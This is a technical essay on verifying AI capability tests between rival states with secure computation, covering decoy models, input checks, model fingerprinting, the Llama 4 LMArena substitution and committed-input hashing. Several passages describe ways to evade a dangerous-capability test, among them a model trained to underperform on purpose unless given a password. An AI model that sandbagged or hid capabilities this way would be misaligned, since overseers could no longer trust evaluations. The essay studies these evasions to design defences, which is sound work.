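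A function is non-cooperatively computable if every party does best by telling the truth and believing the centre when the others do too. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, fails this test. If Alice holds 1 but tells the centre 0, while Bob is truthful, the centre announces the wrong XOR. Alice can flip the announced bit to get the right answer, but Bob believes the wrong one.

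| Bob's bit | True XOR | Centre announces | Alice flips it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bob believes the announcement and is wrong both times, while Alice knows she lied, so she reverses it and is right both times.

Majority voting among three people is different. Suppose Alice again holds 1 but says 0, and the centre announces 0. If Bob and Carol both hold 0, the true majority is 0. If only one of them holds 0, the true majority is 1, and Alice's lie changed the result. She can't tell these cases apart, so by lying she risks not learning the true majority, which is what she cares about most.

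Shoham and Tennenholtz generalize these examples. They prove that when every input and the output are single bits, a function is non-cooperatively computable exactly when it is neither reversible nor dominated. A function is reversible if some party can always undo its own lie by flipping the result, as Alice did. It is dominated if one of a party's two possible inputs determines the result by itself, while the other could lead to a different result. A party holding the first input already knows the result, so it can lie and still have the correct answer. The function AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, is dominated because anyone holding a 0 knows that the result is 0.

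For two parties with one bit each, the theorem rules out all but two of the sixteen possible functions. The remaining two are constant, so computing them requires no protocol. Of the fourteen it rules out, four depend on only one party's bit, so that party knows the result beforehand. Eight are variants of AND, and the other two are XOR and its opposite.

A has less reason than Alice to give its true input. Alice wanted the right answer, which is what keeps people honest in the majority vote. A can test its own model on its own questions, so it already has a good idea of what the model can do. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) observes that a party with more influence over a function tends to have less incentive to cooperate, and that a "dictator" over the result has none. A is close to being a dictator here, since it can move the score from 61% to 22% by changing its input.

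McGrew and colleagues show that no function is non-cooperatively computable when parties care more about keeping others ignorant than about learning the result themselves. Every party in their model has some chance of affecting the output, so the others always get the right answer if it tells the truth but sometimes get the wrong one if it lies. A party that cares most about keeping the others ignorant will therefore lie.

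A's motive is stronger than this suggests, because A wants B to be wrong in a particular direction. Let a pass be worth *G* to A, as before, and a breach of the limit be worth nothing. A then earns *G* by entering the decoy instead of the real model, which would earn it nothing. A state that has only the 22% model earns *G* by entering it honestly. The incentives therefore keep a state honest only if it has nothing to hide, and B holds the test because it doesn't know whether that is true of A.

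Payments can repair the incentives in some cases. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that if the parties' inputs are correlated, small payments are enough to make truth-telling the best strategy for any function of single bits. Suppose Bob's bit is 1 with probability 0.8 when Alice's is 1, and with probability 0.2 when hers is 0. The centre pays Alice nothing if she announces 0. If she announces 1, she receives $1.01 when Bob also announces 1 and loses $3.99 when he announces 0. An Alice who really holds 1 expects

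0.8 × 1.01 − 0.2 × 3.99 = 0.01,

a gain of one cent. If she holds 0 and announces 1, she expects

0.2 × 1.01 − 0.8 × 3.99 = −2.99.

She does best by telling the truth in both cases, even if the function is XOR.

The scheme works because Bob's bit is evidence about Alice's. In the model test, B would need information that varied with A's real model, but the proof assumes B has none. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no payments can make XOR work if the bits are uncorrelated. The payments in the example can also be tiny because Alice's wish to mislead Bob only breaks ties between options she otherwise values equally. Payments to A would have to outweigh *G*, and a state may value a secret weapons capability very highly.

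Even when a function rewards truth-telling, the computation can fail once a real protocol replaces the trusted centre. Halpern and Teague show that if everyone knows a limit on how long the protocol can run, self-interested parties have no reason to send anything useful in the last round. Knowing this, they have no reason to do so in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A protocol of random length avoids the problem, but only for functions that already rewarded truth-telling with a trusted centre. The protocols in *Circuit-Free General-Purpose Multi-Party Computation via Co-Utile Unlinkable Outsourcing* (2021) give rational parties incentives to follow them, but they also cannot guarantee truthful inputs for every computation.

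B could threaten a penalty instead, but a penalty requires detection. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) uses payments to discourage cheating in secure computation, but it excludes false inputs from its model because a payment scheme cannot in general detect them. If B penalizes every rejection anyway, and rejects a decoy with probability *d*, the earlier calculation for tampering applies with *d* in place of ε. With *d* at 0.1%, the penalty must be at least 999 times *G* to deter A. But by the proof above, B rejects an honest state with the same weak model equally often, so that state expects to lose about as much in penalties as a pass is worth.

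## Decoy models and the checks that need no earlier declaration

If A made no binding statement about its models before the test, B can still check the model under test in two ways. B can have the computation reject any model that fails an agreed condition. If A also offers a model to the public, B can compare that model's answers with those of the model under test. How well either check works depends on which decoy A picks.

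### What A could enter

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company selling access to a model might secretly serve instead: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from another family, or a variant it has trained further. Such a company wants to save money, while A wants a low score, so A's choices look slightly different.

The easiest decoy is a weaker or older model, like the one that scores 22%, because A probably has one on disk already. But an old model is worse at almost everything, so B can look for poor performance on other tasks.

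A could instead copy its real model and train the tested skill out of the copy. The copy would still write, translate and program about as well as the original. Training the copy takes more work, and A has to guess which subjects B's questions cover, though it doesn't need to know the questions.

A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer bits. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, and the answers usually change only slightly. A copy that scored 60% instead of 61% would not help A, but a state whose real model scored 41% might get under the limit by using a compressed copy.

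Even if A enters the right weights, the score may not reflect its deployed system. A deployed model usually comes with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from its developer, and often with a search engine or other tools. If the test function accepted a system prompt, A could enter one instructing the model to get chemistry questions wrong. In the example, A enters only weights, so the score describes the model alone, and A's deployed system might do better with its tools.

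A genuine model that underperforms on purpose is a different problem. A might train its real model to fail questions about the dangerous skill unless the prompt contains a password, then use that model with the password every day. Any check of the model's identity would correctly pass, because the tested weights would be the ones in use, but the score would still be 22%. The Volkswagen scandal was of this kind, since people drove the same car that was tested. B would need better ways to draw out a hidden skill, because knowing exactly which model it had tested would not reveal one.

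### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

A well-known substitution in 2025 involved no cryptography. On 5 April, Meta released the weights of a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chat models by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. The score, which the announcement credited to an "experimental chat version", put Meta second on the leaderboard.

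Users soon noticed that the model on LMArena behaved very differently from the one served by other providers. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the difference remained even with Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model optimised for human preference.

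In the comparisons, the entry gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted for style, the entry fell from second place to fifth. The released version later came 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the drop in rank may overstate the drop in quality.

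Whether this was cheating depends partly on the rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven quality on services still adjusting their software.

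When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

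LMArena later tightened its policies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of LMArena's leaderboard, suggests that some of the problems built up gradually through design choices and concessions to certain large providers.

Nobody has suggested that LMArena miscounted the votes. Collecting them with a maliciously secure protocol would have produced the same ranking. People discovered the substitution because Meta had released the other model, so anyone could compare the two.

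### Conditions on the input

A validity predicate is a condition that the computation checks before it gives a result. *Efficient Secure Computation for Real-world Settings and Security Models* (Malozemoff, 2016) gives an example in which several parties average temperature readings and one enters 1000°C. A predicate could reject any physically absurd reading.

Let *v*₁ be a condition on A's model and *v*₂ a condition on B's questions, each equal to 1 if the input is acceptable. Instead of f, the parties compute

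F(*x*₁, *x*₂) = f(*x*₁, *x*₂) if *v*₁(*x*₁) = 1 and *v*₂(*x*₂) = 1, and "no result" otherwise.

F is a function like any other, so any maliciously secure protocol can compute it, but doing so takes a lot of work. Many two-party protocols, like Aumann and Lindell's, rely on scrambled copies of the calculation. The best protocols of this kind that Malozemoff discusses need 40 copies to keep the chance of undetected cheating down to 2⁻⁴⁰, and in the obvious design each copy contains both checks as well as the main function.

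Katz, Malozemoff and Wang (2016), in *Efficiently Enforcing Input Validity in Secure Two-party Computation*, found a cheaper way, which Malozemoff sets out in his thesis. Their protocol still scrambles f many times, but it scrambles each check only once. For A's model, the check works like this:

1. A commits separately to every bit of its model.
2. B scrambles one copy of *v*₁ and encrypts two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. A can unlock only the key that matches the bit it committed to.
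3. A runs the scrambled check with its keys, obtains an output key, and commits to that key without showing it.
4. B opens the scrambled copy, and A confirms that it really computes *v*₁ and not something that would leak the weights.
5. A reveals the output key. If it is the key that stands for "acceptable", the protocol goes on.

One copy is enough because A reveals nothing about the outcome until it has inspected what B sent. In the main computation, A must then prove that its input matches the same bit commitments, so it cannot pass the check with one model and use another in the test.

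Malozemoff estimates savings of up to about 80 times in communication and 56 times in computation, with the largest savings when the check is big and the main function is small. These savings would not carry over to a system built on authenticated shares, which doesn't repeat the calculation 40 times, so a check there adds its own running time. At the 12 seconds per question that Rajore and colleagues measured with semi-honest security, a public exam of 10,000 questions would add about 33 hours to a test that takes under three and a half hours.

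The protocol ensures that A tests the same model that passed the check. Whether that helps B depends on what *v*₁ can detect.

A check on architecture or size achieves very little. The protocol already requires the right number of weights, and A can pad a small model to reach it. In most language models, each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer whose output is always zero changes nothing. A could insert as many of these layers as it needs. If B rejected weights that were exactly zero, A could use very small numbers instead.

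A minimum accuracy is more demanding. Suppose the two states agree that the model must score at least 80% on a public exam in law, history, programming and general science. With made-up but plausible scores, A's options might look like this:

| Model A enters | Public exam | B's secret questions | What B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 86% | 61% | A breach of the limit |
| Older model | 64% | 22% | No result |
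| Compressed copy | 86% | 60% | A breach of the limit |
| Copy without the tested skill | 85% | 22% | A pass |

The check stops A from using the older model unless A first trains it on the exam. The questions and answers are public, so a weak model could memorize them. B could prevent this by keeping the exam secret and entering it alongside its other questions.

Keeping the exam secret doesn't stop a party from substituting a copy of its model that lacks only the tested skill. If a fraction *q* of the exam depends on that skill, the copy's score falls by at most *q*. When *q* is 1%, for example, the copy can fail every question that depends on the skill and lose only one percentage point. An exam of general ability is designed to have a small *q*.

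Two published results are consistent with this, though neither involves a dangerous skill. When Cai and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3-8B, it scored about five points lower than the original on a set of mathematics problems but less than half a point lower on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The loss in mathematics was an unintended effect of compressing one small model, but a check requiring a minimum MMLU score would hardly have detected it.

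The other result is more troubling for B. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Bell and colleagues changed a single parameter in a model that treated groups of people fairly. The altered model was unfair but more accurate, so a minimum accuracy requirement would have favoured the substitute. Agrawal and colleagues note that requirements such as safety and fairness tend to lower accuracy, which can give an owner a reason to switch models.

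B could try to raise *q* by choosing exam subjects close to the dangerous skill. If the skill is making nerve agents, B could add university chemistry, so that A would find it harder to remove the dangerous skill without also making the model worse at chemistry. But an honest state might have trained the dangerous skill out of its best model to stay under the limit. Its model would then be good at chemistry and bad at nerve agents, like A's decoy. If B rejected every model with that profile, it would penalise states that had complied with the agreement.

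B also needs a reason for setting the pass mark at 80%. If A advertises a model that scores 86% on the same exam, B can base the mark on that outside evidence of what A has. If B set this mark without such evidence, an honest state whose best model scores 70% would get no result.

### What B could enter

B can choose its input as freely as A can, and B's questions need not test for the dangerous skill. Malozemoff describes two parties who want the length of the shortest route between two places. One supplies the map, and the other supplies the start and destination, which it wants to keep secret. If the map's owner enters false distances that make the shortest route between each pair of places a different length, it can work out from the answer which pair the other party entered.

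B can do something similar with the score. It picks nine yes-or-no questions it wants A's model to answer and marks "yes" as the correct answer to each. It enters the first question once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on up to 256 copies of the ninth. These take up 511 of the 1,000 places. B fills the rest with questions whose "right answer" no model would ever give.

If the score is 26.1%, the model matched B's answer 261 times. Since 261 = 256 + 4 + 1, it answered yes to the ninth, third and first questions and no to the others. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. A believes it has disclosed a single score, but B has learned nine answers on subjects that may be unrelated to the agreement.

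B could not realistically copy the whole model this way, because it would need more than 11 billion tests. A score out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, while seven billion 16-bit weights contain 112 billion bits. Outputs that carry more information are riskier. Cai and colleagues note that researchers reconstructed the full lists of probabilities behind commercial models' answers by exploiting a setting that adjusts those probabilities. Several large providers then removed or restricted that setting.

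The condition *v*₂ could forbid duplicate questions, but B could reword them. Returning only "pass" or "fail", as Buchsbaum and colleagues propose, cuts the leak to one bit per test. B could still enter questions so easy that any model breaches the limit, and A could not see that the questions were harmless.

### Comparing the tested model with the public one

If A sells access to a model, B can query it like any other customer. B could add probe questions to its secret input and have the function return the tested model's answers to them along with the score. B could then send the same questions to the public service. If the two sets of answers differ too much, A probably entered a different model.

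Comparing single answers isn't enough to identify a model, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, identical models can give different answers. Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most likely word every time, then compared the answers from commercial services with those from their own copies. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. They attributed this to small differences in how graphics chips calculate and in the providers' software.

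A statistical test compares how often each answer appears. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that both models have the same probability of giving answer *y* to probe *x*:

P_tested(*y* | *x*) = P_served(*y* | *x*) for every probe.

The test then works out how surprising the observed answers would be if that were true.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a cheap version for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. Each of their five probes asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

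The auditor first puts each probe to a trusted copy of the advertised model 1,000 times and records the answers. It then asks the suspect service each probe 50 times, or 250 requests in all. For each probe, it calculates

χ² = Σ (*n* − *μ*)² / *μ*,

where *n* is the number of times a model gave a particular answer and *μ* is the number expected if the two models were the same. The sum runs over every answer from both models.

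For example, suppose A's public model outputs 7 in 700 of 1,000 tries, and the tested model outputs it in 26 of 50. The combined rate is 726 of 1,050, or about 69%. If the two models were the same, the tested one would be expected to output 7 about 34.6 times. The chi-squared sum is 7.23. Two identical models would differ by this much or more only about 0.72% of the time, so the probe's *p*-value is 0.0072.

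The auditor combines the five *p*-values with a formula that gives extra weight to very small ones:

*T* = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)], and *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π.

A *p*-value of ½ adds nothing to *T*, while a tiny one adds a very large number. If the other four probes all have *p*-values of ½, *T* is about 8.8 and the combined *p*-value is about 0.036. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor would conclude from one probe that the models differ.

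Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models from 10 families, with each model posing as each of the other 15. They ran 1,000 audits for each of the 240 pairings. When the service was honest, the average combined *p*-value was above 0.5. For most substitutions it was between 0.001 and 0.0001, and for the pairing that was hardest to detect it was about 0.005. They also tested how the number of requests affected accuracy for four of the advertised models. With 50 answers per probe, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time for all four. With 10 answers per probe, the lowest accuracy among the four was about 92%. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

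This kind of substitution is common. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 unofficial resellers' access points with a different fingerprinting tool. Eleven failed the fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official models. Some requests for GPT-5 returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

These results suggest that A would risk detection if it entered an unrelated or much older model. Decoys that are more similar to the real model are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of compressed copies. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy on unrelated models and about 80% on models of different sizes from the same series.

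Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares whole answers word by word. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time, and often barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. It did better on larger models until the provider mixed in answers from the original model. When only one answer in five came from the compressed model, detection fell back to about 5%.

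A copy that has lost one skill probably lies somewhere between a compressed copy and an unrelated model. Miao and colleagues did not test copies of this kind; they tested released models, which differ from each other in many ways. The extra training may or may not change the copy's most frequent numbers enough to reveal the substitution. If A knew the probes in advance, it could train the copy to reproduce the original's most frequent numbers.

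B could get stronger evidence by comparing answers about the dangerous skill itself, but it would have to send its secret questions, or questions much like them, to a service that A runs. Developers often put safety filters around a public model, so the service might also refuse to answer for good reason. The comparison would then show a large difference even if the weights were identical. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could make their audit reject an honest service, and they acknowledge that the audit cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools or other software changes.

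Comparing word probabilities instead of words would help detect compressed copies. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods because even small changes in the weights alter the probabilities. But it works only if the service reveals the probabilities, and in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon, did not.

Secure computation hides B's probes during the test, but A runs the public service and can read every request sent to it. Two hundred and fifty requests to pick a number or a colour are easy to spot. A could answer them with the decoy and answer all other requests with the real model. B could make this harder by sending the probes only after the test, spreading them over many ordinary accounts and hiding them in longer conversations.

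Even a perfect comparison would only show that A had tested the model it serves to the public. A could keep the 61% model on its own machines, sell access to the 22% model and enter the 22% model in the test. The answers would match because the tested model and the public model would be the same. The comparison suits a customer who wants to know whether a published score applies to the product on sale, but B's limit also covers models that A never sells.

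### Other-model soundness

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) deals with proving that a model has produced a given answer. It uses the term "other-model soundness" for protecting a client against one kind of cheating, in which the server runs a different model from the one it promised but runs it properly.

Let *M* be the promised model, *M*′ the substitute and *q* a query. Let Δ measure how far apart two outputs are, and let δ be the largest difference the client will tolerate. A check has other-model soundness with error ε if

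Pr[Δ(*M*(*q*), *M*′(*q*)) > δ and the check accepts] ≤ ε.

Full soundness is more demanding because the server may do anything, including making up an answer that no model produced. In an intermediate version, the server runs a substitute model but may forge the record of its calculation.

The check that Anchuri and colleagues propose uses the network's internal values. Each value *a*ⱼ depends on values in the layer before it:

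*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where the *w*ᵢⱼ are weights and φ is a fixed function. The server commits to every internal value it calculated. The client picks a random value in the last layer, has the server open it together with all the values that feed into it, and checks the equation using the promised model's weights. It then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the step until it reaches the query itself.

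Checking a path from output to input works better than checking one random value in the network, though the single check is simpler. In the experiments, the internal values of different models tended to diverge only in the later layers, and every such path crosses those layers. A single check in an early layer would usually pass even if the model had been substituted.

Anchuri and colleagues prove that the error ε is at most the small probability that models with different outputs have similar internal values, plus the probability that the random path misses a difference that exists. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check always distinguished models that behaved very differently. It takes milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. Anchuri and colleagues leave proving full soundness for language models as an open problem.

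B doesn't need full soundness, because malicious security already forces A to correctly run whatever model it enters. A can then cheat only by running another model, so other-model soundness seems to be the guarantee B is missing.

The definition is less helpful when the decoy closely resembles the real model, because it limits how often the outputs differ and the check still accepts. Suppose A's decoy differs from the real model only on questions about the dangerous skill, and these make up one query in 10,000. A check that accepted every time would still meet the definition with ε at 0.0001. The guarantee would be useful here only if B drew its queries from the dangerous subject. The definition also treats the substitute as a random draw from some pool of models. This fits a company that swaps in a cheaper existing model better than it fits a state that builds a decoy to pass a particular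 check.

The lightweight protocol would also show B some of A's weights and internal values, since it opens them in the clear, although Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to hide them. To check any of the equations, the client also needs a reliable source for the promised model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues assume that the developer published a commitment to those weights when it finished training, but A has published no such commitment.

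## Committing to a model and proving that it was the one used

The check that Anchuri and colleagues propose relies on a commitment that the developer published earlier. The secure computation can use such a commitment too. If A had published one some weeks before the test, the protocol could withhold the score unless A entered the model it had committed to.

Cryptographers call this committed-input computation. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. First, the owner of an input *x* commits to it and sends the commitment to the other party. Later, the owner splits *x* into secret shares and proves that the shares match the commitment. If the proof fails, the protocol aborts.

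The GMW compiler also starts with a commitment, but A makes it on the day of the test, for a single run. Here, A commits before the test and can use the same commitment in any number of later runs.

### The ideal execution with a commitment

Agrawal and colleagues write out an ideal execution for this setting. Their version includes options for covert cheating. Without those options, it goes like this:

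1. A receives its real model, *x*, and sends the trusted party a model *w*. The trusted party stores *w*.
2. A receives some new information, *e*, which stands for anything it learns between the commitment and the test.
3. B receives its questions and sends them to the trusted party.
4. A tells the trusted party either to use *w* or to abort.
5. The trusted party computes the score of *w* on B's questions. A can still abort at this point. Otherwise, B gets the score.

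A now chooses its model in step 1, and by step 4 its only alternative to *w* is to quit.

Step 2 defines what it means to be committed. Agrawal and colleagues count a party as committed only if it cannot make its input depend on anything it learns afterward. For example, a spy might tell A in the last week that B's questions are about nerve agents and not computer viruses. Without a commitment, A could spend that week training the knowledge of nerve agents out of a copy of its model, then use the copy as its input. A could not make this switch if it had committed to the original model before hearing from the spy.

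The trusted party also keeps *w* between runs. If B and C both require the same commitment, A can no longer enter the decoy in one test and its real model in the other.

### Hashing the model inside the computation

The most direct method uses an ordinary hash commitment,

*c* = h(*x*, *r*),

where h is a hash function such as SHA-256 and *r* is a random string. On the day, A enters a model *x*′ and a string *r*′. Besides the score, the parties compute h(*x*′, *r*′) and show it to B, who compares it with *c*. If the digests match, *x*′ must be *x*, because A cannot feasibly find two models with the same digest. B learns nothing new from a digest it already has.

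The hash and the test use the same shares, so A cannot give one model to the hash and another to the test. The comparison is also a validity predicate that depends only on A's input, so the method of Katz and colleagues, which scrambles such a predicate once instead of 40 times, works here too.

An ordinary computer can hash A's whole model in under a minute, but hashing it inside a secure computation takes far more work. The parties have to run SHA-256 as a circuit of simple gates, most of which combine two bits. XOR gates work like addition, so they add almost no work, but AND gates work like multiplication and require the parties to exchange data. Cryptographers therefore estimate how much work a circuit takes by counting its AND gates.

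Wang and colleagues put the size of a SHA-256 circuit at 22,573 gates. The circuit processes 512 bits at a time, so a model of *S* bytes needs

(8*S* / 512) × 22,573 gates.

A's seven billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 14 gigabytes, or about 219 million blocks of 512 bits. Processing those blocks would take 4.9 × 10¹² gates. A one-terabyte model would need 3.5 × 10¹⁴ gates.

Delays between messages also matter. In protocols based on secret sharing, the parties exchange messages for each layer of AND gates, and SHA-256 has 1,607 layers for each block. It normally processes blocks in sequence, so A's model would require about 350 billion exchanges. At a millisecond each, these would take 11 years.

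A Merkle tree removes most of this delay. The parties hash all the blocks in parallel, then hash the digests in pairs, and repeat until one digest is left. For A's model, this takes about 29 levels of hashing and fewer than 47,000 exchanges, which last less than a minute at the same speed. However, it roughly doubles the number of hashes.

Even so, the measured times are long. Agrawal and colleagues took 133 seconds to hash half a megabyte with SHA3-256, a newer standard hash function, under covert security. They estimate 35,500 seconds for 2³⁰ bits, or 134 megabytes. A's model is about 104 times that size, so at the same rate the hash would take around six weeks and require about 128 terabytes of communication. The parties would need to hash the model only once per test, not once per question, but answering all 1,000 questions takes less than four hours at the semi-honest speed that Rajore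 and colleagues measured.

### Cheaper hashes

Researchers have looked for checks that need less computation. In 2007, Stanisław Jarecki and Vitaly Shmatikov published a protocol for two-party computation on committed inputs, but the number of slow public-key operations it needs grows in proportion to the size of the whole circuit. Carsten Baum's 2016 protocol uses universal hash functions, which are simple but safe only if the cheater has to choose its data before it knows which function the checker will pick. The protocol also reduces the work for parts of a circuit that depend on one party's input, such as a check on A's model.

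Agrawal and colleagues developed a similar idea into what they call an indexed hash function. SHA-256 has to withstand an attacker who knows exactly which function to attack and can search for collisions for years. If B secretly picks the function on the day of the test, a much simpler one will do. The method works as follows:

1. Before the test, A cuts its model into blocks of *b* bits.
2. A takes a public list of indices. For each index *i*, it reduces every block to a single bit by a rule that depends on *i*. It then hashes the resulting string of bits, together with *r* and *i*, using an ordinary hash function.
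3. A signs and publishes the digests for all the indices.
4. On the day, B secretly enters one index. The parties compute the digest for that index from the model A has entered, and B compares it with the one A published.

The ordinary hash function now handles only one bit from each block. When *b* is 1,024, its input is about a thousandth the size of the model.

In the simplest version, the index selects some of the bits in a block, and the rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Suppose a block is 1011 in the committed model and 1001 in the decoy. The index 0110 selects the two middle bits. They are 01 in the committed model, which gives 1, and 00 in the decoy, which gives 0, so B notices the switch. The index 1100 selects the first two bits, which are 10 in both models, so B misses it. An index exposes this change whenever it selects the third bit, as half of all indices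 do. The same fraction of indices exposes any other change to a block.

This version uses about one AND gate per bit of the model. Agrawal and colleagues recommend a variant that uses about half a gate per bit. It masks each block with random-looking bits generated from the index, combines the masked bits in pairs with AND gates, and checks whether the number of 1s in the results is odd. They prove that no indexed hash function with a short output can use substantially fewer AND gates. With fewer, a cheater could change the model without changing the input to any AND gate. Such changes satisfy a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, so at least one exists and is easy to find.

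The savings are large:

| Hash function | AND gates per bit | A's 14 GB model | A 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 44 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| SHA3-256 | 35 | 3.9 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| LowMCHash-256 | 14 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Indexed hash | 0.5 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹² |

LowMCHash-256 is a hash function designed for secure computation. Agrawal and colleagues caution that the cipher it is based on is fairly new and that researchers have already found attacks on it.

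In their experiments, the indexed hash checked 2³⁰ bits in 591 seconds, about 60 times faster than they estimated for SHA3-256. At that rate, checking A's model would take about 17 hours. Preparing the published list for 2³⁰ bits took 5.9 hours on a single processor, but A does this only once, outside the secure computation, and can divide the work among many machines.

The length of the list depends on how often B is willing to miss a switch. Let *q* be the largest fraction of indices on which two different models may agree. The list then needs at least

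(σ + *b* + 1) / (2(*q* − ½)²)

entries, where σ limits the risk that the random-looking masks happen to work badly. With σ = 40, *b* = 1,024 and *q* = 5/8, this comes to 34,080 digests, which fill about a megabyte.

### A three-in-eight chance of detection

With *q* at 5/8, B is guaranteed only a 3/8 chance of detecting a switch. A can halve this chance by preparing the list dishonestly. Of the indices where its two models give different digests, A publishes the real model's digest for half and the decoy's for the other half. Each model then fails on only half of those indices, so A can enter either one with only a 3/16 chance of exposure.

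This is still a big change from ordinary covert security, under which A could enter a decoy at no risk. The earlier calculation for tampering now applies to substitution too. If a false pass is worth *G* to A, a detection rate of 3/16 deters A only if its loss from exposure would be more than 13/3 (about 4.3) times *G*.

Agrawal and colleagues make exposure more damaging to A by letting B prove the switch to others. A signs both the published list and the digest from the test, so if the two digests disagree, B can show the signed copies to any other state as evidence. B cannot fabricate this evidence because it cannot forge A's signature.

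If A refused to sign the digest from the test, B would have no proof of cheating, but it would not accept the score either. If A also receives a result, it could enter a model it never committed to, read its own result and quit before B checked anything. Agrawal and colleagues suggest preventing this by withholding A's result until B has finished the check.

If A prepared the list honestly, repeating the check at 59 independently chosen indices reduces the chance of missing a switch to (5/8)⁵⁹, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. But each check uses half a gate per bit, so 59 checks require about 30 gates per bit, nearly as many as SHA3-256. If A might have mixed two models in its list, B needs 134 checks, which require more gates than SHA3-256.

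Agrawal and colleagues found a way around this in theory. They first pass the model through an error-detecting code, which adds redundant bits so that even a one-bit change alters many parts of the encoded model. They then give each part its own index. For very large inputs, the number of gates falls back towards half a gate per bit, and a change is almost certain to be detected. They did not test the method, but they estimate that it brings no benefit at a million bits and believe that a tuned version would outperform ordinary hashing at a billion. A's model has 112 billion bits.

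### Converting a commitment into shares

In *Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) design a commitment that fits the arithmetic of authenticated shares, so the parties do not need to hash the model inside the computation.

Wang and colleagues use it in SecDVA, a system for data markets. A buyer wants to know how much a seller's dataset would improve the buyer's model before paying for it. The seller does not want to reveal the data, and the buyer does not want to reveal the model or its test questions. The seller is in A's position, with a dataset in place of a model, and has a reason to cheat, for instance by padding or handpicking the data it enters so that the dataset looks more valuable. SecDVA therefore makes the seller commit to the dataset first.

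The commitment to a list of numbers *x* has three parts: a public random matrix *H*, a list *d*, and a smaller commitment to a secret list *r*. (This *r* is a list of numbers and not the random string of a hash commitment.) The entries of *r* are random, but nearly all of them are zero. They are related by

*d* = *x* − *rH*.

The product *rH* masks *x*, so *d* looks random to anyone who does not know *r*. This relies on the learning parity with noise problem being hard, as cryptographers believe. The commitment is binding because A has already fixed *r*, and *r* and *d* together determine *x*.

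The next step is to give the parties shares of *x* with valid tags. The tags described earlier had the form *t* = *K* + Δ·*x*, with a secret Δ known only to the checking party. In SecDVA, each party holds one part of the secret, Δ₀ for A and Δ₁ for B, and one piece of the tag. The pieces *T*₀ and *T*₁ must satisfy

*T*₀ + *T*₁ = *x*(Δ₀ + Δ₁).

A and B first run Sun and colleagues' protocol, committed vector oblivious linear evaluation. It gives A a list *M* and B a list *K* such that

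*M* = *K* + *r*Δ₁,

and it works only if A uses the *r* it committed to. From then on, neither side needs to send anything. A computes

*T*₀ = *rH*Δ₀ + *MH* + *d*Δ₀,

and B computes

*T*₁ = −*KH* + *d*Δ₁.

Adding the two gives

*T*₀ + *T*₁ = *rH*Δ₀ + (*M* − *K*)*H* + *d*(Δ₀ + Δ₁).

Since *M* − *K* is *r*Δ₁, the middle term is *rH*Δ₁, and the sum becomes

(*rH* + *d*)(Δ₀ + Δ₁) = *x*(Δ₀ + Δ₁).

This is the tag the parties wanted. Because *rH* and *d* add up to *x*, they can also serve as A's and B's shares of it, respectively.

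As a small example, let *x* be a single weight, 7, with numbers wrapping around at 101 as before. Let *r* be (0, 3, 0) and *H* be the column (12, 45, 88). Then *rH* is 135, which wraps around to 34, and *d* is 7 − 34, which wraps around to 74. Let Δ₀ be 5, Δ₁ be 9 and *K* be (20, 8, 61), so that *M* is (20, 35, 61). A's formula gives 47 and B's gives 51. They add up to 98, which is 7 × (5 + 9).
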